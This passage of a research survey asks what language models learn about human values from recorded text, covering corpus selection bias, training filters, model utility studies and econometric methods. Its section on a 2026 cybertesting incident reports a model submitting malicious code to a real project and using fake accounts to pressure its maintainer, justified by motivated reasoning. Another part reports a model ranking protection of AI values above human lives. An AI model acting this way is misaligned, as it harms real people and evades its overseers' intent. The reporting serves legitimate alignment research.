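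The sources in *ProgressGym* are also lopsided. More than two thirds of the text, by length, comes from a collection of legal documents. Qiu and colleagues say the text is mostly English, doesn't represent most human cultures, and comes from different sources in different periods. They report that religion was most prominent in the 16th century, which fits the history of the Reformation. But as with Google Books, a change in the kinds of documents could produce a similar peak.

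Training a model from scratch on old text avoids the problem of starting with a modern one. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one trained on 54 billion tokens from before 1913. In Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, a Zurich team writes that it hopes to use such models to reconstruct "historical belief spaces".

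Levine and colleagues set Talkie's cutoff at 1931 because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States, so the cutoff doesn't reflect which books people thought worth keeping. They used mainly English text because they are native English speakers and needed to check the sources themselves. The model can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list several of his laws, so some later text got into the training data.

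*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that a historical model isn't like a person sampled from the past. Historical records have long-known biases concerning everyday speech and marginalized people. Which documents survive, how they are scanned, which texts are chosen for training and the training itself can each add to those biases. The Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor reports in *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) that three researchers found serious historical distortions in Talkie, which the article's title calls exclusionary, racist and sexist. A model that repeats the prejudices of published authors is evidence of what publishers printed in 1930, but not of how many people shared those prejudices.

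*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer as particular writers between 1831 and 1930 might have. One question asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A British government commission wrote in 1882 that his support was decisive. Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, wrote in 1922 that Indians had helped to introduce Western education themselves and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memo. A model that learned mainly from official reports could present the commission's view as what people in India believed.

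To include people whom a random sample of library books would mostly miss, Underwood and colleagues searched for books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. This makes the test fairer to those people, but it still leaves out anyone who never had the chance to write. None of the models they tested was fully convincing as a writer from the past.

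### Filters for training text

Developers of modern language models have far more text than they want, and much of it is advertising, computer code or repeated legal notices. They therefore use quality filters, programs that decide which pages are good enough to train on. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues used OpenAI's published description to rebuild the filter for GPT-3. They trained it to distinguish trusted sources (Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended) from a random sample of web pages. The filter then gave high scores to new text that resembled the trusted sources.

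These sources already reflect the choices of particular groups. One training collection drew on web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, and in 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In a copy of this collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentioned most often, seven were American presidents and only one, Queen Victoria, was a woman.

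Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They then compared each school's average score with facts about the school and its area. With the other factors held constant, each of these differences went with an average score about one percentage point higher:

- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree
- 14 percentage points more of the population living in urban areas
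- home values twice as high
- four times as many students

The filter therefore favored writing from large schools in wealthy, educated and urban areas. Each effect was small, and together they explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject made a much bigger difference. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. The comparison between schools didn't adjust for subject, so part of the advantage of wealthy areas could come from their students writing more about national politics.

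The filter's scores also bore little relation to other standards of quality. It scored articles from unreliable news sites about as highly as articles from reliable ones. For essays from an English exam for foreign students, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. The filter scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below Pulitzer-winning nonfiction, and even below fan fiction.

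These results apply to a filter from 2020, and developers of newer models may use very different ones. Gururangan and colleagues note that some filters remove pages containing banned words, which disproportionately excludes writing by and about minority groups. They argue that every filter involves a judgment about whose language is worth including. A newer filter could therefore avoid the bias toward wealthy areas but have a different one.

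Gururangan and colleagues didn't train a model on the filtered articles, so their study can't show whether a model trained on them would pick up the filter's preferences. Talkie allows a more direct test of how the choice of text affects a model. Besides Talkie, Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation, but on modern web text. Underwood and colleagues checked how often each model gave a genuine historical answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones.

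| Task | Talkie (text before 1931) | Twin (modern web text) |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Write a passage for a given context | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 44.0% | 34.1% |

The differences must come mainly from the text, so the choice of training data clearly affects which text a model rates as likely. But sources written a century apart differ much more than a rich school's newspaper differs from a poor one's. The test also measures knowledge and style rather than values. To find out whether filtering changes a model's values, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered text and compare their moral judgments.

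### Judgment, power and accident

The best argument that keeping a text reflects considered judgment is that it can take a lot of effort. Camps and colleagues assume that a scribe needed about three months to copy a typical 200-page manuscript, whereas a photograph takes a second. If people in several countries went on paying for copies of a story for 200 years, many of them must have decided that it was worth the cost, rather than simply reacting to its novelty.

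However, only people with money could make that decision, and expensive manuscripts were also more likely to survive. Kestemont and colleagues cite estimates of about 20% survival for expensive manuscripts and 7% for ordinary ones. If people made 100 copies each of two works, one in luxury volumes and the other in plain ones, we would expect about 20 copies of the first to survive and 7 of the second, even if readers valued both equally. Political power can also skew what survives. Gururangan and colleagues cite historians who found that official archives favored the accounts of colonizers over those of the people they ruled.

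Some manuscripts survive because an owner decided that the text was worthless. Parchment is tough, so people cut up old books to strengthen the spines of new ones, or to make small boxes and tailors' measures. Part of one collection of stories survived as stiffening in a bishop's miter. Its survival is evidence that an owner thought the text worthless, not that later generations treasured the stories.

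People sometimes deliberately keep things they don't endorse. A library may keep a racist pamphlet so that historians can study it, and a developer usually keeps a web page as training text to make a model more capable, whether or not anyone agrees with the page.

Judgment therefore seems easier to see in works that many people paid to have copied over a long period than in works that survive in a single copy by chance. Medieval library catalogs could help researchers distinguish judgment from chance, because they list books that have since disappeared and so provide a baseline for seeing which kinds of books later owners looked after. But the catalogs come from well-protected collections and often leave out cheaper manuscripts, so they would reveal least about the books that ordinary people owned.

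## What language models have learned about values from recorded text

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text that people wrote, other people kept, and developers' filters let through. In post-training, developers shape the model's behavior, for example by using raters' choices between answers. Pretraining is the largest attempt so far to learn from what people chose to record, so if records contain much recoverable information about values, language models are a good place to look for it. But the models most people use have been through both stages, so a sensible answer to a moral question could come from the recorded text, the raters, or both.

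### Why predicting text could teach a model about values

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives a reason to expect that training a system to predict things will teach it about human values. A simulation of every molecule in a person would predict everything that person does, but nobody could easily find the person's values in it. Neural networks can't handle that much detail, so they have to summarize. For example, some networks that nobody taught about trees contain a neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to them. The concept of a tree keeps the information that makes a difference to things far away and leaves out details that don't, such as the positions of the tree's cells.

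Wentworth calls such concepts natural abstractions. He expects "human" to be one too, with values as part of it, much as a branching pattern is part of a tree. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of prediction systems will end up with a simple internal representation of human values. Much of his uncertainty is about whether the argument applies to properties of things, such as values, as well as to the things themselves.

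A language model predicts what people write rather than everything they do, which weakens the argument somewhat. People may not write down the values they share most, like the hotel guests who never mention the bed. But a model has to predict novels, laws and advice columns as well as reviews, and accurate information about what people want would help with all of these. The argument is therefore stronger for values that affect many kinds of writing than for those that people rarely have reason to mention.

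### What needs attention in a picture

Researchers can test a model's grasp of what matters to people by showing it a scene and asking what needs attention. In *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) generated 12 pictures of home life, such as a pot boiling over and a dog throwing up on a carpet. They asked 14 researchers and professors to name the relevant element in each picture, if there was one. They then gave the same task to GPT-4o and four versions of LLaVA, an open model, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common human answer. The best version of LLaVA scored 42%, GPT-4o 33%, and the worst version of LLaVA 14%, although the differences between models weren't statistically significant.

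People might not have scored much higher, even though these scores look low. The most common answer for the dog picture was that the dog was sick, but only 5 of the 14 people gave it, so one of them chosen at random would have had a 36% chance of matching it. The other nine named the dog or the stain, saw nothing relevant, or commented on the picture itself.

Some of the mismatches reflect well on the models. In a picture of a woman who had slipped in a bathroom, most people just pointed out the woman, while most models expressed concern for her health. Others were failures. Given a picture of a man crying in the shower, one model stressed the importance of keeping the bathroom clean. The models date from May 2024, and 12 pictures are too few for a precise estimate, so the test is weak evidence of what current models can do.

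### Choosing what is worth learning

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model's judgment of what is interesting to help a program in a simulated world keep learning new skills without anyone choosing its tasks. An established method is to practice tasks on which the program's success rate is changing, which avoids those that are too easy or currently impossible. But a program can make progress forever on trivial variations, such as new ways to arrange the silverware. Researchers had tried to define "interesting" with a formula, but programs found ways to score well without doing anything interesting. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that people write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing should be able to tell the difference.

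Their method, also called OMNI, works as follows:

1. Test the program regularly on every task, and keep two running averages of its success rate, one of which responds to changes more slowly than the other.
2. Use the size of the difference between the two averages as the task's learning progress, with extra weight for tasks on which the program rarely succeeds.
3. Tell a language model which tasks the program already does well, and ask which of the others people would find interesting to learn next.
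4. Multiply the weight of every boring task by 0.001, then pick the next task at random in proportion to the weights.

In symbols,

chance of practicing task i = L(i) × m(i) / total

where L(i) is the weight from learning progress, m(i) is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one, and the total is the sum of L × m over all tasks. This has the same form as the formula for a share of the record, with learning progress in place of the baseline and the language model's judgment in place of the recording rate.

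The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues labeled 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the program could never complete. If the program were making equal progress on all 105 tasks it could complete, the interesting ones would get 14% of its practice without the language model and over 99% with it.

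The table shows the median number of tasks, across ten runs, that the program had learned by the end of training. BabyAI is a simple world of rooms, balls and keys. "Learned" means a success rate of at least 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and at least 60% in the kitchen.

| | Random tasks | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
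| BabyAI (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulated kitchen (no fixed number) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In the kitchen, GPT-4 made up new tasks instead of choosing from a list. The other two methods got randomly generated tasks, which were often too hard. Much of OMNI's advantage there may therefore come from GPT-4 proposing feasible tasks rather than interesting ones.

In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI did almost as well as a version that used a perfect list of interesting tasks. But the researchers wrote that list themselves, and in Crafter the boring tasks were repeats of the interesting ones, so the result mainly shows that a language model can recognize repetition. OMNI also handled boring tasks that were combinations or rewordings of interesting ones.

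The Crafter results may nevertheless be useful evidence about pretraining alone. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3 and cite the original 2020 version, which OpenAI had pretrained but not post-trained. OpenAI later released post-trained versions under similar names, so we can't be certain which version they used. The instructions also included worked examples of choosing interesting tasks, so the model didn't have to rely entirely on what it had learned from text.

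*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the method by having a language model write both the tasks and the simulated worlds as code. The system keeps an archive of tasks that a simulated robot has learned or failed to learn. To create a new task, it picks one from the archive at random, retrieves the most similar ones, and asks the language model for something new and worthwhile that the robot could learn. The model then writes the world, the reward and a test for success. Because the model saw only part of the archive, the system makes a second request before the robot starts training, to check whether the new task is interesting compared with the closest existing ones.

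In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the second check rejected one. The robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and then one with both. It failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later tasks that involved crossing platforms did not include pushing.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no archive and a version that never asked for interesting tasks. The full system's tasks were significantly more varied. It also scored higher on a measure of progress that counts tasks the system has created and solved, if they are interesting compared with earlier ones. However, a language model decides which tasks are interesting enough to count. The full system selects its tasks in much the same way, so it would probably score well even if people found its tasks dull. Fifty people also checked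 the system's judgments of whether the robot had completed a task and agreed with 72.7% of them, but this did not test its judgments of which tasks were interesting.

Even a model that could perfectly identify interesting tasks wouldn't necessarily identify the ones people want done. A program may learn more from picking locks than from closing doors, though most people would rather it closed doors. Zhang and colleagues also expect any model of what is interesting to become unreliable once another system learns to score well on it, because that system will find tasks the model overrates. They propose to keep updating the model with people's judgments, which are explicit feedback.

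### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how models weigh one good thing against another, which sorting tasks into interesting and boring doesn't require. They gave models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Models sometimes favor an option because of its position, so the researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders.

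They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. They assumed that each outcome x has an average utility, μ(x), and that its utility varies around this average with standard deviation σ(x) each time the model considers it. The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²])

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number. Suppose x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and both standard deviations are 1. The model would choose x with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76% of the time.

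Mazeika and colleagues fitted this equation to the choices that 23 models made among 500 outcomes. It fitted the choices of larger models better, and those choices were also more consistent. A model's choices are inconsistent if it chooses a first outcome over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. The largest models did this in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes.

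To compare lives in different countries, the researchers used outcomes that involved different numbers of people, and fitted a curve for each country:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between their lives depends only on a and the difference in b. The formula is the same as for disasters in the news, and the rate is just as sensitive to the slope. If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake.

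By this method, GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues say the same model may deny favoring any country's people if someone asks it directly.

GPT-4o's ranking doesn't match the amount of attention American news pays to each country. A model that copied that pattern would favor Americans and people in rich countries. Many writers argue that the world neglects people in poor countries, and GPT-4o may have learned from them. Raters may also have rewarded answers that avoid favoring rich countries, and the model could have overcorrected. Both explanations are guesses, and neither accounts for the high value the model places on Japanese lives. Whatever the cause, a model's priorities can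 differ greatly from how often subjects are recorded in one well-known part of its training text.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pretraining shapes these priorities, because more capable models from different developers make more similar choices and probably learned from much of the same text. However, developers also use similar methods and instructions in post-training, which could produce the same convergence. Further training can change a model's choices. When the researchers trained a model to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, its political bias decreased, and the change carried over to new scenarios.

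They also found that a simple calculation on a model's internal activity could predict the utilities they had fitted to its choices, and that its predictions were more accurate for larger models. This resembles the simple representation that Wentworth expected, but it represents what the model chooses, which may differ from what people value.

### The same choice in a Reddit post

An exchange rate usefully describes a model only if it stays about the same from one task to the next. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* with more than 1.2 million choices by five models. They asked each question on its own and as part of four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. For the writing tasks, they added two lines to tell the model what it was writing, then let it reason for a few hundred words before choosing.

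About half the choices involved 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions of the world, sums of money, animals saved and changes to AI systems. The models' broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Models generally preferred saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to being in debt. But the order of similar outcomes often changed, and so did the rates at which models traded one outcome for another.

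Trhlik and colleagues calculated an exchange rate by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the highest rate across the five settings by the lowest. A result of 2 means the rate doubled from one setting to another.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank significantly | Median change in exchange rate | Change exceeded by a tenth of pairs |
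|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.7-fold | 21-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.2-fold | 5-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.3-fold | 22-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.5-fold | 37-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.7-fold | 25-fold |
| Average | 61% | 2.47-fold | 22-fold |

The largest changes probably overstate the instability, because dividing by a utility close to zero makes the exchange rate very sensitive to small changes in that utility. If one outcome's utility stays at 2 while the other's rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the exchange rate falls from 20 to 5, although the second utility has risen by only 0.3. These cases affect the median less. Exchange rates also varied in comparisons with large sums of money, whose utilities should be well above zero. The median change in the rate between money and human life was 1.9-fold.

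Rewording the question had less effect than changing the task. In a second experiment, the models compared countries on questions such as which has cooler people or is more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's answers. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

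Trhlik and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, and they calculated exchange rates differently from Mazeika and colleagues, so their results don't show how much GPT-4o's tenfold preference for Japanese lives would change. A 2.47-fold change would reduce a tenfold preference to about fourfold, but it could reverse a twofold one. Human life had the least stable ranking of the six kinds of outcome, perhaps partly because models value lives in different regions almost equally, so a small shift can reorder them.

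Asking the question on its own doesn't reveal a model's true values either. Without a writing task, the models reasoned in a formal, hedged style like that of a school essay, and only the Reddit rankings differed more from those in other settings. Some safety-relevant results appeared only in particular settings. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

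We would expect something like this from a model that learned from many people's records. Reddit users, journalists and students write for different audiences and have different priorities, and a model that predicts all of them has to learn the differences. Trhlik and colleagues think pretraining is the more likely cause, and cite research suggesting that post-training mostly affects style and format. They leave open whether the task changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants.

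A more direct test would give a model the same choices before and after post-training. Researchers could also give those choices to Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, and to its twin trained on the modern web. The evidence so far suggests that models have learned people's broad priorities, such as putting lives before money, but that the models' exact exchange rates are too unstable to use as a measure of what people value.

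### Knowing what people value and caring about it

A model that knew exactly what people value might still not act on that knowledge, and researchers disagree about how much the knowledge alone would help. The dispute concerns older arguments from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In an essay by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from the building's center. A machine that grants wishes literally might throw her out of the building. The person also wanted her to be unhurt but hadn't said so, and people value too many things to list them all in a wish.

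Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, says GPT-4 showed that specifying human values is easier than MIRI had suggested. GPT-4 usually gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and does what people mean rather than what they literally say. Developers could therefore ask such a model whether an outcome is good or bad, instead of writing down everything people value. Barnett thinks the model's answers are approaching the quality of an average person's, but doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

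A common reply is that getting an AI to understand human values was never the hard part. Barnett quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote that most of the problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", rather than deciding what to point it at. A model might understand what its developers intended and have no motivation to do it. MIRI's technical agenda compares this to contraception. People can learn that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce, but knowing this doesn't make them object to birth control.

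Barnett answers that MIRI had described both parts as hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, who tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and ends up flooding the room. Soares called it a fairly realistic picture of AI and said Mickey's instructions had left out other things he cared about. That omission is a problem with the instructions, whether or not the broom is motivated to follow them.

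Barnett's proposal depends on how good the model's answers are, regardless of what MIRI once thought. His evidence is mostly ordinary experience with GPT-4, which is fairly convincing for simple questions. Trhlik and colleagues' results give reason to doubt the model's answers to harder ones, since its answer to a difficult trade-off may depend on whether it is writing an essay or a Reddit post. Zhang and colleagues' warning also applies. A powerful system that searched for the highest-scoring outcome might find one that the model had wrongly rated as excellent, even if the model was right about nearly everything else.

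Wentworth also thought knowledge would be the easier part. After pretraining, developers train a model on data about what people want, such as raters' choices. The model can do well on this data by using its idea of human values or by learning how the raters decide, including their mistakes. Wentworth hopes for data that is good enough to point the model toward human values but too noisy for it to learn the raters' habits, and he admits that such data may not exist. He gives this a 10 to 20% chance of working if pretraining has produced a simple representation of values. Multiplying that by the 70% chance he gives pretraining of producing one yields 7 to 14%, which fits his overall estimate of about 10%.

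### Attacks that a model calls harmful

An incident in July 2026 let researchers compare a model's statements about harm with its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

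In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. In long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly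 about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. A further section telling it not to attack worked much better, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. For those three, the way the researchers asked about harm is unlikely to explain the result.

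The models may have known the attack was harmful and carried on regardless, as in the reply to Barnett, or they may have failed to use what they knew. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A difficult hacking task gives a model many things to work on besides the harm, which a direct question would make it consider. Image models showed a milder form of this gap between knowledge and behavior when they wrote captions mentioning people who weren't in the image, then preferred captions without that mistake.

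Forgetfulness can't explain everything, though. Mythos 5 often justified its attack with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were ordinary mistakes, we would expect some to suggest that the maintainer was real. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, because the conclusion allowed the model to continue its task.

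The experiment supports Barnett's narrower claim, because the models could usually identify the harmful outcome once they had enough information. But it counts against his further expectation that near-future AI systems wouldn't fail badly at tasks like filling the cauldron. Mythos 5 pursued its goal in a way nobody intended, much as the broom did, even though it could explain what was wrong with doing so. The setting was unusual, with safeguards off and a task that called for hacking, so the result doesn't show how often models in everyday use do things they can identify as wrong.

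Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's post-training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without details of how Anthropic trained it. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, was the only one that never attacked. This may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. If so, its restraint is weak evidence of how it would act when it didn't suspect a test.

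## What econometrics says can be recovered from selected records

Bird photographs, film ratings and omissions in text all raised identification problems. Econometricians, who develop statistical methods for economic data, have studied such problems for decades because people also select themselves into jobs, insurance plans and surveys. They have worked out what extra information would resolve these problems and how much remains uncertain without it.

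### Records without a baseline

As the owl and crow example showed, nobody can work out recording rates from the records alone. The same 9 photographs of crows and 10 of owls could also have come from a walk with 90 crows and 1,000 owls. People would then have photographed 10% of the crows and 1% of the owls, the reverse of the original rates.

Ecologists call such records presence-only data, because they show where people found a species but not where people looked and found nothing. *The role of passive surveillance and citizen science in plant health* gives an example in which the public reports 100 sightings of a pest. If people inspected 1,000 places, the pest was present in 10% of the places they inspected, but if they inspected 100,000, it was present in only 0.1%.

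Ecologists usually want to know the baseline, and people's recording habits get in the way. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data*, show a map on which koala sightings cluster near roads and cities, which probably reflects where people go rather than where koalas live. They model the density of sightings at a place as

density of sightings = exp(α + βx)

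where x describes the place, such as how much forest it has. The records determine β, which measures how sightings vary with forest. But α only scales the density up or down until it matches the total number of records, so it contains no information about how many koalas there are. Even if people are equally likely to report a koala anywhere, the records give only relative numbers, such as twice as many koalas in one forest as in another.

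The same limit applies to recording rates when the baseline gives only shares. Complete eBird checklists showed which birds people recorded more readily than others, but not what percentage of turkeys they photographed. The randomly chosen songs on LaunchCast gave actual percentages, because the researchers knew how many songs were in the set and which ones each person rated.

Some ecologists have tried to recover absolute rates by assuming that the rates follow a particular curve. For example, they might assume that the recording rate rises with a bird's size along an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%. Under that assumption, if the relative rates level off among the largest birds, those birds must have a rate near 100%, and all the other rates can be calculated from that. In another 2013 article, Hastie and Fithian objected that this answer comes from the assumed curve. If the real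 curve levels off at 50%, the records look the same, but every rate is half as high.

Wang, Samarasekara and Stone agree in *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence* that the problem has no definite answer without a further assumption. They found that one method of this kind often failed even when its stated conditions held, and they propose adding local knowledge instead. For birds, the true recording rate for one species would be enough. If we already know that people photograph owls ten times as readily as crows, and we learn that they photograph 10% of owls, we can conclude that they photograph 1% of crows.

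### Separating interest from ability

Even a correct recording rate combines people's interest in recording something with their ability to record it. If 10% of the people who see an owl photograph it, then 20% may want a picture and half of those manage to take one, or 50% may want one and a fifth of those manage it.

An instrument can separate the two explanations. If researchers lent excellent cameras to a random half of the walkers, everyone in that half who wanted a picture could take one. Their recording rate would be 20% under the first explanation and 50% under the second. The method relies on the assumption, called an exclusion restriction, that the cameras affect recording only by making it easier. If having a good camera also makes people more interested in owls, the recording rate will be higher than the share who were interested before.

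The instrument also has to be strong. If the cameras only double people's chance of success, that chance rises from 50% to 100% under the first explanation and from 20% to 40% under the second. The recording rate is 20% either way, so researchers can't tell which explanation is right. They need to know how close the cameras came to removing the obstacle.

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a method for a related problem, in which researchers can observe what they want to study only for the people in their records. His best-known application was to wages, which researchers observe only for people who have a job. Hotel reviews have the same problem, because they show only the opinions of guests who wrote one. If satisfied guests are more likely to write reviews, the average review will be more favorable than the average guest's opinion.

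Heckman treated this as a missing term in the calculation. If opinions and the inclination to write both follow bell curves, then

average among reviewers = average among all guests + c × λ

where c measures how closely opinions go together with the inclination to write. The number λ depends only on the share of guests who write. It is about 1.75 when 10% write and 0.80 when 50% do, and it falls to zero when everyone does.

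Suppose a hotel sends reminders to a random half of its guests. Without a reminder, 10% of guests write a review, and their reviews average 4.38 stars. With a reminder, 50% write one, and the average is 3.90. The averages differ by 0.48 and the values of λ by about 0.96, so c is about 0.5. For the reminded group, λ is about 0.80, and subtracting 0.5 × 0.80 from 3.90 gives an average of 3.5 stars for all guests, including those who never wrote. The exclusion restriction here is that the reminder doesn't change what guests thought of their stay.

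Without the reminders, researchers could still use the method, but the result would depend heavily on the assumption that the hidden factors follow a bell curve. The data might provide little evidence for or against that assumption.

The Olympics served as an instrument for disaster coverage, and the ratings of randomly selected songs removed self-selection over songs altogether. The studies of bird and landscape photographs had nothing comparable. Good weather, for example, makes photography easier, but it would not be a valid instrument because it also changes which birds are around and who goes out to see them.

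### How much remains without an instrument

If no instrument is available, researchers can still work out which answers the records rule out. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from the late 1980s. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people write about an event, and 160 of them approve of it. If all 800 silent people disapprove, approval in the whole group is 160 out of 1,000, or 16%. If they all approve, it is 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. In symbols,

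s × a ≤ approval in the whole group ≤ s × a + (1 − s)

where s is the share who write and a is the share of writers who approve. The width of the range is 1 − s, the share who stay silent. With a million people and 200,000 writers, the range would still be 80 percentage points wide.

Further assumptions narrow the range of possible approval rates. If people who approve are at least as likely to write as people who don't, approval can't exceed the 80% found among writers. If they are also at most four times as likely to write, approval is at least 50%. Either assumption could be wrong, but a reader can see how each one affects the range. For example, if people who approve were 16 times as likely to write, which was the ratio for loved and hated songs on LaunchCast, only 20% of the group would approve.

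An instrument can help here too, without assuming a normal distribution. Suppose reminders persuade 600 people in a similar group of 1,000 to write, and 360 of them approve. The approval rate for that whole group is then between 36% and 76%. If researchers assigned the reminders at random, the same range should apply to the first group.

Medieval stories roughly meet the conditions for such bounds, because researchers have estimated how many existed. If 68% of the works survive and 30% of those feature a dragon, then between 20% and 52% of all the works featured one. The true range may be wider, since the 68% estimate is probably too high. For web text, nobody knows how many people could have written about a subject and didn't, so even these bounds can't be calculated.

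### Options people didn't notice

People can choose only from the options they notice, and observers rarely know which options those were. In 2014 the economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti showed that, under certain conditions, an observer can infer both preferences and attention from choices alone. In their model, a person notices each option with a fixed probability and picks the best of those they notice. The chance of choosing option x is therefore the chance of noticing x times the chance of missing every better option.

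Suppose a walker has room for one more photograph and would rather have a kingfisher than a heron. The walker notices a heron 80% of the time and a kingfisher, which is small and fast, 30% of the time.

| Birds present | Photographs kingfisher | Photographs heron | Photographs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Kingfisher only | 30% | | 70% |
| Heron only | | 80% | 20% |

When both birds are present, the walker photographs the heron almost twice as often as the kingfisher, so an observer who saw only those walks would probably conclude, wrongly, that the walker prefers the heron. On walks without the kingfisher, the heron's share rises from 56% to 80%, because the walker had sometimes photographed the kingfisher instead. On walks without the heron, the kingfisher's share doesn't change, so the walker must prefer the kingfisher.

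This requires many choices by the same person from different known sets of options, including occasions when they chose nothing. It also assumes that the presence of one option doesn't distract people from another, for example that a heron doesn't distract a birdwatcher from a kingfisher. Kim and colleagues' study of news feeds came closest to these conditions, since the researchers knew which eight posts each person could see. But people could react to several posts, and the study wasn't designed to test the effect of removing a single post.

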